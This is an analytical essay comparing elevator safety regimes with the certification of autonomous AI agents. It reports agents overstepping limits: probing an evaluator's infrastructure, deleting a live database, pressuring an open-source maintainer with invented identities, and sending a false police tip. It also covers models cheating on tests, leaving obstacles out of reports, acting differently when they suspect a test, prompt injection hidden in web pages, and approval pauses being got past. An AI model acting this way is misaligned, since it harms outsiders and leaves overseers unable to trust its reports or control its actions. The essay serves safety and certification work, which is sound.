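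Sion and April's requirement that a verifier gain nothing from approval could apply to human certifiers too. A regulator could assign them to developers at random and have developers pay into a common fund. Lee and colleagues' registry would let outsiders compare approved systems. If developers also had to report accidents, outsiders could see which certifiers had approved agents that kept causing them. Insurers could also act as certifiers. An insurer that has to pay when an agent deletes a database has good reason to be strict, and insurance inspectors persuaded many owners to install elevator interlocks. But insurers need records of past losses to set fair prices, and there are still few for AI agents.

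## Where the elevator comparison fails for open-ended AI agents

Most proposals for certifying agents include at least one safeguard used for elevators and similar machines, such as inspection, a defined operating domain or a permit that lapses when the system changes. Whether these safeguards will work for agents depends on how much an agent resembles an elevator.

The comparison has merit. Interlocks, inspection, and a brake that made stopping safe made elevators safe enough to run unattended, and no record of billions of trips was needed first. Operators gave less protection than people supposed, and some owners kept them only because tenants were nervous. Approval prompts for AI agents look similar, since Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. A developer who insists that a human approve every command may be gaining little safety,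 like the tenant of 1954 who wanted an attendant to press the button.

### Short and long lists of harms

In a ten-storey building, an elevator with collective control has 10 buttons in the car and 18 on the landings, which can be lit in about 268 million combinations. Nobody could test them all, but this wasn't necessary because the car could seriously hurt people in only a few ways, such as falling, running too fast, moving with a door open or closing its doors on someone. An interlock that keeps the car still while a door is open works whichever buttons are lit.

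Elevators were manageable because they could cause only a few kinds of harm, even though they could encounter many situations. An agent that can type commands on a computer can encounter many situations and also cause many kinds of harm. It can delete files, publish them, spend money, change who has access to a system, or write a new program that does something else.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a behaviour that nobody had put on the list. During a hacking exercise that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert, and the attempt failed because AISI had secured the infrastructure well. Every model that AISI checked for cheating broke the rules of its exercises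 some of the time.

Inspectors can test an elevator at its limit by loading the car to its rated weight, but an open-ended AI agent has no equivalent rating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do.

### Stopping halfway

An elevator car that loses power stays where it is, held by its brake. The passengers are stuck, but waiting rarely makes their situation worse. But some of an agent's jobs are more dangerous half done than finished or never started.

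Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 supplier invoices, and someone stops it just after it has sent the 400th payment but before the bank confirms it. The agent's records show 399 payments. If it resumes from those records, it pays the 400th supplier twice. If it starts again from the beginning, it pays 400 suppliers twice. If nobody restarts it, 600 suppliers go unpaid.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), repeating an interrupted action is safe only if the action has the same result however often it runs, the receiving system recognises and discards duplicates, or there is evidence that the first attempt never took effect. For example, a bank could discard duplicate payments if each payment had a unique number.

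A data migration is harder to stop safely. Suppose someone halts an agent after it has copied half of a company's customer records to a new database. Staff may have corrected an address in the old database after the agent copied it, and new orders may be going into the new one. Neither database is complete, so someone has to finish the migration or reverse it, and both take many more actions.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four kinds. The examples below come from these two jobs.

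| Kind of action | Example | What to do after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (repeating it changes nothing) | Marking an invoice as received | Run it again |
| Reversible | Copying a record while the original still exists | Delete the copy |
| Compensable | Paying a supplier too much | Ask for a refund, at some cost |
| Irreversible | Emailing customers' bank details to a stranger | Nothing restores the earlier situation |

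*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rewinding the agent's conversation doesn't undo a change to a file or a request already sent.

The stop button may not work either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, if the agent had planned two actions for the same step, pausing one did not hold back the other. For example, if an agent plans to issue a refund and email the customer, the email goes out while a person is still considering the refund, and refusing the refund cannot recall it. Khan also found actions that ran twice after a pause, and others that took effect after someone had cancelled the run.

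When real models drove these frameworks, the fault appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs, but that rate depends heavily on the tasks. In more natural customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear.

An elevator's door contact is more dependable because it cuts the circuit that lets the car move, no matter which buttons are pressed. Khan built a software equivalent, a gate outside the framework that every outgoing action must pass through. It blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond per action, but it cannot stop actions that can bypass it.

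Even an agent that stops may not resume properly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted web agents mid-task to change the request and found that even capable ones often continued with outdated assumptions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a better procedure, in which the agent holds its queued actions, saves its place, reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit permission to continue. Someone therefore has to design a safe state for each job an agent does.

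### Hostile inputs

A malicious passenger can make an elevator stop at every floor by pressing every button, but no combination of buttons can disable the interlock that prevents it from moving with its doors open. Disabling the interlock requires access to the wiring.

An agent receives its user's instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, as text. A web page can contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to send the agent's files to a certain address. An agent may also drop a limit that the user set at the start when it shortens a long history to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists this failure alongside hidden instructions.

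Claude Code's automated mode resisted every hidden instruction in the tests Anthropic commissioned. But the 3/*n* rule holds only if future trials resemble past ones, and an attacker, unlike a worn elevator cable, can read about the tests and try something else. Attackers can also make a rare fault common. In a demonstration by Khan, ordinary tasks had not reliably produced the kind of plan that got past the approval pause, but injected text did.

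### People who never chose to use it

Elevators mostly endanger their passengers and the people who work on or near them. Someone walking past the building is in no danger.

An agent with an internet connection can reach anyone. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise that it had run 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) report that agents from Anthropic sent a false tip to a real police department.

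AISI had asked the agents to hack, given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the figure of 10 in 122 is not an estimate for office work. But the test does show that agents can hurt outsiders such as the maintainer, who had no contract with AISI and no way to refuse to take part.

This also affects how quickly anyone notices the harm. A trapped passenger presses the alarm, and the building's owner hears about it within minutes. But an outsider who receives a false message may not know that an agent sent it, let alone whose agent it was.

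### One flaw in every copy

The fatal accident at 285 Madison Avenue came from one mechanic's mistake in one elevator, and inspectors found no others like it. Machines of the same design can share a fault, as the 2000 series trains in Yokohama did, but such a fault can affect only as many trains as the railway has.

Agents that run on the same model can share a flaw and fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails each year, and specialists can help the company that runs it. If the failures all come from a single flaw that some event triggers once every 1,000 years on average, the average is still one failure a year, but all 1,000 agents fail on the same day, and there may not be enough specialists to help every company.

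Switching suppliers offers limited protection. The fault Khan found appeared in four independently designed frameworks, and AISI saw rule-breaking in models from different developers.

Identical copies also have an advantage, because one correction can reach all of them in a day. An improvement to elevators can take decades to reach old buildings.

### A new machine every few months

Some early elevator laws required an inspection every three months, and the inspector normally found the same machine each time. METR published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Its evaluation of the successor, Mythos 5.1, came 84 days later, and its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 came 69 days after that. An inspector visiting every three months over that period could have found a different model each time.

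Such updates reset the failure count, and they can make behaviour better or worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test using hard or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An owner who relies on those reports to find out what went wrong would have been worse off after the upgrade.

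### Agents that suspect a test

Building staff could pull the nails out of the fuse box before an inspector arrived, but the elevator itself ran the same way whether or not anyone was watching. Evaluators cannot assume this of an AI model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), whose authors include AISI staff, reports that frontier models can often recognise that they are being evaluated. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their newest models show more signs of this than earlier ones.

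Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its results improved when it was told the test's correct purpose and got worse when it was told a wrong one.

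*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the more worrying pattern, from a small experiment that its author calls tentative. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version.

Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2 and linked them to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous.

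A simple calculation shows what this does to test evidence. Suppose an agent completes *n* test tasks without a destructive action, but in a fraction *a* of them it behaved well only because it recognised the test. Those tasks say nothing about real work, so the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3/*n* to

3 / (*n*(1 − *a*))

With 10,000 tasks and *a* at 0.9, the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the agent recognises every test, testing can't show anything about its behaviour at work, however many tests are run. The tester also doesn't know *a*. It is probably highest for the most dangerous situations, since a chance to steal a password looks more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet.

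If models do worse in tests than in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen found, a developer could also reject an agent that would have worked safely. Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion that it is being tested, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

### What the comparison's defenders can reply

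Elevators were a less closed system than described above. Safety codes were still gaining protections decades after passengers began to ride alone, so engineers had accepted unattended elevators without a complete list of hazards.

This reply is right about hazards, but most of those later rules dealt with new causes of old harms, such as being crushed or falling down the shaft. The exception was an attack by another rider, which no interlock could prevent.

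Driving is a better precedent than elevators because no one has a complete list of what can happen on a road. California asks companies to name the conditions their cars cannot handle, then collects reports and restricts a permit when something turns out to be missing, as Waymo's freeway ban shows. But the harms from driving are easier to list than their causes, because a car does nearly all its damage by hitting something. A car can also hit only what is near it, which limits how many people it can hurt in a minute.

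Owners can reduce the number of ways an agent can cause harm by confining it. An agent with no tool for sending email cannot email a stranger. If a payment system blocks any payment above $500 and caps the total at $5,000 a day, and the company checks its accounts once a week, the agent can misspend at most $35,000 between checks. Like an interlock, such a limit doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so it holds after a model update and even if the agent follows a hidden instruction or acts as though it is being tested.

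A spending limit caps only one owner's losses, though. If a flaw affects 200 companies that use the same agent, they could together lose $7 million in one week while staying within their limits.

Owners can also make actions reversible. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares a way to undo each step before the work begins and, if something fails, undoes the completed steps in reverse order. Another system, STRATUS, records what the agent has done so that a separate agent can undo it. Both systems depend on there being a way to undo the action, and on it succeeding. A refund requires the supplier to return the money, and nothing can undo the leak of a password. For those cases, a developer can hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue and check them before release, which has reduced irreversible mistakes in experiments.

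Confining an agent to certain tools prevents it from doing jobs that require other tools. Confinement also fails if a permitted tool is general enough to replace a withheld one. For example, an agent without an email tool can write its own email program if it is allowed to write and run any program on a computer with internet access.

### Sorting invoices and running a company's systems

One agent might sort incoming invoices into 12 folders, while another might manage a company's computer systems by installing updates, restarting servers, changing staff access and altering databases.

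| | Sorts invoices | Manages systems |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Choose one of 12 folders | Almost anything an administrator can do |
| Halted midway | Unsorted invoices wait | May leave a database half moved or a server half updated |
| Hostile input | A supplier's invoice can get itself into the wrong folder | Text in a log file or web page could lead to a change in access rights |
| Outsiders | Suppliers paid late | Customers whose data the company holds |
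| One flaw in every copy | Many companies misfile the same kind of invoice | Many companies lose service together |
| New model | Compare it with the old one on past invoices | Past work covers few of the rare emergencies |
| Suspicion of a test | Real past invoices look like ordinary work | A staged emergency may look staged |

The elevator comparison suits the invoice agent well. The agent has only one tool, which makes most harms impossible, it can stop at any time, and an owner can rerun 10,000 old invoices overnight to see whether a new model does worse. The owner still has to check what happens after the sorting, because later steps can add harms even if the agent stays the same. If another program automatically pays everything in the folder marked "approved", then putting an invoice in that folder spends money, and a hidden instruction in an invoice could earn its writer thousands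 of dollars.

For the systems agent, the comparison fails on nearly every row. The Cursor agent that deleted the live database of the company PocketOS had this kind of broad access. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that three months of customer data disappeared, and that the founder blamed his suppliers while many people online blamed him. His customers had no part in choosing the agent or its permissions.

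Confinement can help with parts of the job. Restarting one of ten identical web servers is fairly close to an elevator trip, since the other nine keep running and the worst likely result is a slower website. Reading logs changes nothing, and carries little risk if the agent cannot send them anywhere. Software outside the model can allow these two tasks and refuse the rest. Changing access rights is riskier because it can remove the limits on everything else the agent does. A migration is also riskier because it has no safe stopping point unless someone builds one. If the owner gives the agent a single administrator password for all these tasks, that password permits the riskier ones along with the others.
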